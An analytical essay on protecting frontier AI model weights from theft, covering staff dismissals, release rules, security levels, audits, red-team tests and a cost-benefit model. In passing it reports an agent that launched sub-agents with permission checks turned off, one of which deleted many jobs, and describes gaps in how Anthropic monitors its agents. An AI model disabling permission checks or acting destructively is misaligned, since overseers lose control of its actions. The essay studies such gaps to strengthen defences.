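At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

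Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

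On 9 October OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company claims that an investigation found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. OpenAI has not described the breach publicly. It may have legal reasons not to if the breach was serious, but silence would also suit it if the breach was trivial. The statements refer to sensitive information and don't mention weights.

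Both sides agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of Korbak's job and also part of the stated grounds, which is enough to identify a problem. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with safety groups so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Requiring Apollo to tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts Apollo is at least a clear rule, but it makes it hard for staff to warn an assessor about OpenAI without OpenAI knowing.

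A company can protect its weights without such a rule. It can forbid staff from sharing weights, keys, customer data or architecture with anyone outside the company, and state in writing that they may discuss incidents, test results and broken safety promises with approved evaluators. It should also give written reasons for any dismissal under the policy, and let a body outside the company's management review them.

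### Sorting models before release

Moonshot has published one of the few explicit rules for deciding what to release, which thezvi quotes. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that it kept the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro below what it could have produced. Moonshot also says it intends to raise the hacking ability available in open weights over time, partly to help defenders.

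The rule is weaker than it sounds because Moonshot compares its model with the best closed ones. Moonshot could publish a model nearly as good at hacking as the restricted GPT-6 Astra without breaking its rule. A comparison with models people can already download would be stricter and would measure the harm that publication adds.

A developer could sort each new model in this order:

1. Protect the weights as if the model were dangerous until the sorting is finished.
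2. Test the model as a criminal would have it, with the refusals removed and some further training in hacking or biology. If the developer plans to publish a version without a dangerous ability, it should test whether further training restores the ability.
3. Compare the results in each dangerous area with the best open-weight model. Also compare them with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of a year earlier.
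4. Ask whether defenders could use a delay to prepare, as they can with software flaws.
5. Estimate how much the model would speed up a rival's AI research.
6. Have an outside evaluator check the results, and choose the strictest category that any of them calls for.

| Category | When a model belongs there | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | It adds little, in any dangerous area, to what people can already download | Everyone |
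| Share under conditions | It adds a dangerous ability, but vetted users can do more good than harm with it | Vetted users through the developer's servers, and outside researchers; the public gets a restricted version |
| Keep closed | It could help kill many people or do much of the work of building its successor, or the tests can't rule this out | Selected staff and embedded evaluators |

The fixed baseline in the third step prevents small capability increases from adding up unnoticed. If each release is 10% more capable than the last open model, each adds little, but the sixth is 61% more capable than the first.

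Under this procedure, Mythos Preview belonged in the middle category in the spring of 2026. GLM-5.3's release in August removed most of the reason to restrict Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, but a developer would still have to check its biological risks separately before publishing it. Developers should move models towards publication only as the evidence improves or defenders catch up, because they can later release a model they kept closed for too long but cannot undo publishing one too early.

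## Checking whether the protection is real

Outsiders can check little of a company's claim to have reached SL3, because the evidence is inside the company and publishing much of it would help a thief. For the claim to be useful, the company has to state which attackers the protection should stop, which copies of the weights it covers and who tested it. Without those details, a true claim can still mislead, for instance if it leaves out the copies that researchers use.

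### What is known of companies' levels

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but noted that no company states its level publicly. She added that some seemed much lower, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark bans weights from laptops, so a company that allows this hasn't finished SL2, however good its other defences are.

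Public commitments are easier to compare. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how they plan to manage the most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%.

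These scores measure what companies promise, so they depend on how thorough a company's document is, not how good its security is. They are better evidence of how easily outsiders could hold a company to its word. The results on that are poor, since most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes one of the more specific public claims about weight security. It says that ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, aims to protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The claim excludes states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary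 access.

That definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. ASL-3 is therefore a weaker claim, despite the matching number, and amounts roughly to the part of SL3 that deals with outsiders.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept these limits in its next report and added that no frontier developer can currently stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' security, but RAND thought the same in 2024. Anthropic also expects the problem to grow, partly because new computing sites have uneven security. As Anthropic blocks distillation and checks customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

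Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic does not claim to have reached SL4 itself.

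### Written controls

The first check is to read the company's list of controls. Anthropic's list has ten, including a limit on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to the weights, and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices. An auditor could compare a company's list with the 262 controls RAND published for SL3.

A list of controls doesn't show where each one applies or whether it is switched on. In its August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six, according to rud.is. The redactions are reasonable because thieves read these reports too, but they leave the public unable to tell which four controls have no caveats, though a board member can ask to see all the caveats.

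A control can exist on paper but not in practice, as happened with one of Anthropic's misuse safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate its models' answers worked without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The Next Web covered this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

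Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The incident didn't involve weights, but an alarm on the weights could fail in the same way and leave an equally clean record. So a board should ask when each control last blocked something or raised an alarm. If a control has never done either, somebody should trigger it on purpose.

### Independent audits

An outside auditor can check that a control works, but usually within limits the company has agreed to. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common security standards. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over several months. Passing would be good evidence of orderly security, but these standards weren't written with the theft of model weights in mind.

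Auditors also work from samples, so they can miss wrongly approved requests for access to the weights, and a thief needs only one such approval. If staff wrongly approve 2% of requests and the auditor examines 25, the chance of finding even one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

The auditor's independence matters as much as the method. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that the section didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. That section was about AI doing research, not security, but METR's willingness to disagree in public makes its reviews more credible.

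Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, and in February the company said its models did not yet require one. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

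The August report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web. An AI reviewer can read far more than a human auditor has time for. But Anthropic trained this reviewer, and if alignment is hard, the model is a poor judge of controls partly meant to contain it.

### Hired attackers

A team of outside hackers can try to copy a decoy file of weights under realistic conditions. If the team succeeds, the company is not at the security level it claims. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the team may have missed a way in.

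Suppose a board thinks there is a 70% chance of a serious hole, and a good team would find such a hole 60% of the time. After one failed attempt, the chance of a hole is:

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 48%

After three failed attempts by independent teams, it is about 13%. Hiring the same team three times would reduce it by less, because the team would probably overlook the same things every time.

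The rules of the test also limit what it can show. A team that may attack only over the internet can't test whether dishonest employees, compromised suppliers or intruders could get at the weights. According to Anthropic (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to have outside experts simulate dishonest employees and compromised suppliers, and to test its buildings against intruders, though it described these plans as non-binding. Even a very good commercial team is a weak substitute for a state's hackers.

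Over three weeks in February and March 2026, Anthropic let an outside tester from METR attack the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Since one person found several in three weeks, there are probably more. The board should ask how long the testers had, what they were forbidden to try, and whether they came back to test the repairs.

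### Tests of staff

Companies test employees by sending them fake phishing emails, or by having a stranger try to follow them through a locked door. The most relevant test for weights is to submit an access request that the second approver should refuse. If people approve it because a colleague seems to be in a hurry, the two-person rule does little more than delay access.

A small test that nobody fails can still miss a real weakness. If 3% of staff would fall for a trick, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 100 does. At that rate, a company with 50 people who can reach the weights might have one or two whom a thief could deceive. Tests also can't reproduce the pressure of a real operation, because an employer can't carry out threats against a worker's family or pay a million-dollar bribe.

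### Detection drills

In a detection drill, someone with permission copies fake weights out of the network without warning the security team. The company then compares how long the team took to stop the copying with how long a real theft would take. If a thief could compress the weights and copy them out in 14 hours, a team that takes three days to react would be too late to stop the theft.

A drill tests only the systems in which the company runs it. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use checks a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other traffic, where the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating took place. At the 0.2% rate, if an agent's misbehaviour spread over 100 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of sampling at least one.

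In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of machines. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this because the jobs were missing. Copying a file removes nothing, so the same gap in logging could have hidden a theft of weights.

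### What silence tells

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's weights by hacking. How reassuring that is depends on how often a theft would become known. If p is the estimated chance of a theft before considering the silence and k is the chance that a theft would become known, then the chance after hearing nothing is:

p × (1 − k) ÷ (1 − p × k)

If theft seems 50% likely and would become public only 20% of the time, the absence of a public report lowers the estimate to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%.

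| Chance that a theft would become known | Estimate after silence, starting at 50% | Estimate after silence, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

The chance that a theft becomes public is the chance that the company notices it multiplied by the chance that the company then discloses it. The 20% could come from a 40% chance of noticing and a 50% chance of disclosure. A board that hears about every theft the company notices can learn more from hearing of none than the public can, and would lower its estimate of the chance that a theft has happened from 50% to about 38%. If better detection raised the chance of noticing to 80%, the board's estimate would fall to 17%.

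The lack of any known theft is also stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen the weights than that states have not. Criminals often reveal a theft by demanding a ransom or selling what they took, while a spy agency has good reason to keep it secret. Recent thefts are harder to rule out than older ones, because companies can take years to discover an intruder.

### Checks that law requires or companies promise

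Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories have to supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories are also supposed to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Each company sets its own security goal, but a regulator can ask whether its measures match that goal. A company could arguably comply by naming only unsophisticated insiders.

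METR (2025) has published a free template for such frameworks, with parts on security measures and independent outside assessors.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

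Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which would be a stronger check than publication. Their value for weight security will depend on whether auditors test the defences or only compare a company's conduct with its own framework. The audits may never start if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its limits on state audit rules.

The White House accord of September 2026 promises internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The separate federal review of new models doesn't cover weight security, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish details of the framework behind the review. Conner noted in October that it was still unclear who had access to the framework.

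Evaluators who work inside the companies could fill part of the gap, but OpenAI didn't ask any of its four assessors to examine its defences against theft. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators. A security specialist with a clearance and permission to report a pass or fail against a named RAND level would add more here than another alignment expert.

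### Signs of failure

Changed deadlines are the easiest sign for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) records changes to the company's security goals, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording. One project was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about the prototype |
|---|---|
| 19 February | It was one candidate among several; the company would choose and start one to three projects by 1 April |
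| 2 April | An inventory of components, with a first analysis of costs and timelines, would be ready by 15 May |
| 5 May | The deadline moved to 30 September, because staff were working on broader security improvements |
| 19 October | The company had "broadly achieved" the goal, but had not focused on physical security |

Anthropic's record here is mixed. It gave a sensible reason for the delay and ended up building working prototypes as well as an inventory. But it declared success without the physical security that its original plan included. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, while in October it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic calls these targets public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one has no formal penalty. Its next target is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements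 by 1 July 2027, and outsiders can't easily verify whether it has done so.

Weakening the definition of a level is more serious, because a company can then pass without improving its security. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. The change may have corrected a commitment that was broader than Anthropic had intended, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it.

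In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised that, after RAND's report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had put in place. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the list had never appeared. Anthropic has since published its ten controls, but it has dropped the old lists of required controls as "overly rigid". Fixed lists do go out of date, but without one, nobody outside Anthropic can show that a required control is missing.

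These changes are visible because Anthropic keeps a public log. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers had also weakened commitments, sometimes without a change log or a justification, so a company with no recorded changes may still have weakened its commitments.

Exceptions for research staff are the hardest sign to see from outside. Researchers have good reasons to want the weights, and each exception can look harmless on its own. In February Anthropic considered testing a system in which its researchers would use models only through an API, without handling the raw weights, but it chose other projects first. A board can ask how many people can copy the weights, how many exceptions are in force and when each expires. If the number of exceptions rises as a release approaches, the company is weakening security to meet its schedule.

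## A worked calculation across levels of alignment difficulty

Whoever sets a security budget has to combine the estimates of theft, misuse, lost lead, harm and cost into one decision. Nobody knows most of these inputs well enough to produce a reliable total, but working through the sum shows which of them matter most. The formula is:

net value = sum over difficulty levels of P(d) × [(p₀ − p₁) × M(d) − H(d)] − C

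- P(d) is the probability that alignment is easy, intermediate or hard.
- p₀ and p₁ are the chances that somebody steals the weights within two years, without the protection and with it.
- M(d) is the harm that a theft would add.
- H(d) is the harm that the protection itself does, for example by provoking a rival or shutting out researchers.
- C is what the protection costs, in money and slower research.

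M, H and C are all in billions of dollars, and the net value is the average of V over the three cases.

The core of the formula comes from the economics of ordinary computer security. In *Economic Aspects of Cybersecurity*, Loeb (2014) describes a model he built with Lawrence Gordon. The benefit of security spending in this model is the fall in the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss a breach would cause, and the net benefit is that amount minus the spending. Loeb warns that nobody can measure the benefit precisely, because that would require knowing what the losses would have been without the spending.

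M combines the extra misuse with the lost lead. It is mostly misuse when alignment is easy, but in the intermediate case it also includes the safety work that the developer no longer has time to do.

### One invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that protection costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 15%, so p₀ − p₁ is 0.35.

| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
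|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, P | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Harm that a theft adds, M | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Harm prevented, 0.35 × M | 7 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Harm done by the protection, H | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm prevented minus harm done | 4 | 18 | 0.5 |
| The same, multiplied by P | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

The last row adds up to 10.3, and subtracting the cost leaves a net value of 5.3. The protection is worth buying, but almost 90% of the benefit comes from the intermediate case.

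M is smallest in the hard case because the original model may cause a disaster whether or not anyone steals it. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues similarly that, since nobody yet knows how to align AI, the big companies don't have a safe situation for hobbyists with published models to ruin. It adds that even if the companies did gain control, the best open-weight model would be about six months behind, which limits the danger. The argument from this lag is much weaker for theft, because a thief can take the newest model. The essay therefore supports a low M in the hard case but not in the intermediate one.

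The developer pays the $5 billion no matter how hard alignment turns out to be, so V is −1 in the easy case, 13 in the intermediate case and −4.5 in the hard case. The weak form of the claim is true in this example and the strong form is false.

The weak form holds across a wide range of opinions about alignment. If the probabilities of the easy and hard cases stay in the same ratio, the average is positive when the intermediate case has a probability above about 16%. The threshold is about 7% for someone who rules out the hard case and about 26% for someone who rules out the easy one. Anyone who gives the intermediate case a probability above about 26% should therefore accept this purchase, however they divide the rest.

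M in the intermediate case matters far more than any other input. A figure of $60 billion could represent a one-in-1,000 chance that a theft leads to a disaster costing $60 trillion, roughly half of what the world economy produces in a year. If the chance is one in 100, M is $600 billion and the net value rises from 5.3 to almost 100. Different estimates of this chance probably explain much of the disagreement about how much to spend.

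### How likely a theft is

The 50% used for p₀ is close to the two-year total of 51% in the earlier example of an exposed developer, but there is little evidence for any particular figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments about it, so p₀ should differ between companies.

Three other sources suggest that p₀ is not tiny:

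- In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, put a 41% chance on one of four large American developers disclosing before 2027 that hackers had stolen its weights. Few people were trading, and two traders who explained their bets, apparently both bots, thought the chance was only about 18% and 25%.
- Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, reports a strong consensus in polls at AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.
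- *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) found that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its war games. Players in a game risk much less than a government does, so they may steal more readily.

The 15% for p₁ is the middle of the range implied by a demanding target for SL5, that a top-priority state operation should fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. Dean's standard is a 95% chance of stopping an attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months, which may not be stricter. If an attacker made an independent attempt every two months, the chance of at least one success in two years would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. That is only slightly better than a p₀ of 50%, and the net value would be −6.5. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that stops the first will often stop the next, so Dean's standard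 implies a two-year figure between 5% and 46%.

Protection is a net benefit in this example only if p₁ is below about 29%, which may be hard to achieve for a file in daily use. Insiders alone could account for much of the risk. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the leading American company's staff secretly work for the other side. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people with access to the weights is over 99%, but it falls to about 10% if only 20 people can copy them. A spy would still have to get past a second approver, so the chance of theft is lower than the chance of having a spy.

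### What changes the answer

| Change to the example | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| H is 4 in the hard case | 1.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 5.1 |
| H is 30 in the hard case | 1.2 | 9.0 | −5.3 | −0.1 |
| M is 36 in the intermediate case | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| M is 15 in the intermediate case | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| p₁ is 30% | 0.3 | 4.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
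| The theft happens before the protection is ready | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −8.0 |

Raising H from 3 to 4 in the hard case makes that term negative even before subtracting the cost. There is reason to expect more harm in the hard case, because safety may then depend on governments agreeing to a pause and checking that everyone keeps to it. According to the full report behind the 23 policy recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), some tools for verifying what a data centre does would give spies and disloyal staff more ways to attack it. A site built to keep everyone out may therefore be harder to inspect.

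The total barely changes, though, because the hard case has a probability of only 20%. H in that case would have to rise almost tenfold to bring the total to zero. Provoking a rival to attack could do that much harm, but that danger exists in all three cases, and an H of 8.3 in each would be enough to bring the total to zero.

A lower M would threaten the total more. Rivals also close the gap by distillation and by copying methods. Earlier estimates suggested that weight security keeps about 60% of its value for the lead if these routes take half the lead, or a quarter if they take five months of a seven-month lead. Applying those fractions to the intermediate case gives an M of 36 or 15, compared with a break-even point of about 30. *Against racing to AGI* adds that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could also erase much of a developer's lead.

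M could also fall because stolen weights become less useful. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training and instead spend 100 times more on running the model. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year, and not the much larger cost of running the model. At that rate, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would fall to less than $5 million in two years. But the thief's saving does not measure the harm to everyone else, since a few thousand answers are enough for some crimes. Fist and colleagues also report that leading companies use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, so development has not become a minor expense.

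Other policies could raise M. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months and think that tighter chip controls and less distillation might extend it to more than two years in the best case. A theft would then erase far more, so protecting weights is worth more to a country that is also restricting its rivals' access to chips and distillation.

The net value turns negative if the cost exceeds $10.3 billion. A stricter test is Loeb's rule of thumb that, in a wide range of circumstances, a firm should spend no more than 37% of its expected loss. The expected loss without protection is 0.5 × 38, or $19 billion, where 38 is the average of M over the three cases. The limit is therefore about $7 billion. A company that bears only a tenth of the loss would spend at most $0.7 billion, far below the $5 billion that makes sense for everyone together.

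The last row of the table describes protection that arrives too late. Dean estimates that, after the theft in *AI 2027*, a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise weight security from SL3 to SL5. Players in the war games often discovered late that a theft had undone their work. Even if only 40% of the thefts that the protection was meant to stop happen before it is ready, the net value falls to zero. Counting only two years somewhat undervalues buildings and vetted staff, which would go on protecting later models.

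### Buying less protection

A positive net value means that this protection is better than none, but a cheaper version may be better still. Suppose that a package costing $1 billion cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 30% and does only $0.5 billion of harm. Its net value is 0.2 × 38 − 0.5 − 1, or $6.1 billion, compared with $5.3 billion for the expensive package. The expensive package prevents another $5.7 billion of harm from theft, but it costs $4 billion more and does $2.5 billion more harm itself.

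This pattern is common in security spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on the Gordon–Loeb model, explains that each additional dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that the chance never reaches zero. A budget-holder should therefore run the calculation once for each step up in security, counting only what that step adds. SL4 or SL5 can still be the better choice if M is large. With an M of 120 in the intermediate case, the expensive package is worth 15.8 and the cheap one 12.1.

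### The low-regret test

Fist and colleagues propose a different test for AI policy when the risks are uncertain. They look for "low-regret" measures that meet five criteria. The table applies those criteria to two ways of protecting weights, but the judgements in it are not theirs.

| Criterion | Require SL5 of every leading developer now | Write shared guidelines and build one secure government site |
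|---|---|---|
| Targets only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Partly, since it would cover models that add little danger | Yes, if only sensitive models go there |
| Doesn't slow the spread of existing AI abilities | No, since a closed network can't serve the public | Yes |
| Costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely | No | Yes |
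| Doesn't put cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage | Yes between American companies, no against foreign ones | Yes |
| Doesn't create an apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse | Doubtful, since it gives officials a say over every leading model | Probably |

Their own recommendation is close to the last column. They want defence and intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and to build a prototype that could take in a company's most sensitive weights in an emergency. They cite a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger site that runs finished models.

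The low-regret test is easier to pass than the strong form because it allows a small loss in some cases, but it is stricter than the weak form because a large gain in the intermediate case can't make up for a large loss elsewhere. The $5 billion package passes the weak form but would lose $4.5 billion in the hard case, which is hard to call low regret. The cost criterion would probably miss that loss because it covers what happens if the risks turn out to be small, which is closest to the easy case. A budget-holder who uses the test should also check what happens in the hard case.

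Cheap measures can pass all three tests. Suppose the larger government site costs $0.3 billion, does no harm of its own and lowers the chance of theft by only five percentage points. V is 0.7 in the easy case, 2.7 in the intermediate case and 0.2 in the hard case. The strong form is therefore true of the site, although it is false of the $5 billion package. The five points are a guess, and they depend on companies moving their models to the site before a thief takes the copy at the training site. If the site lowered the chance of theft by less than three points, V would be negative in the hard case, though the average would stay positive as long as the reduction was more than about 0.8 points.
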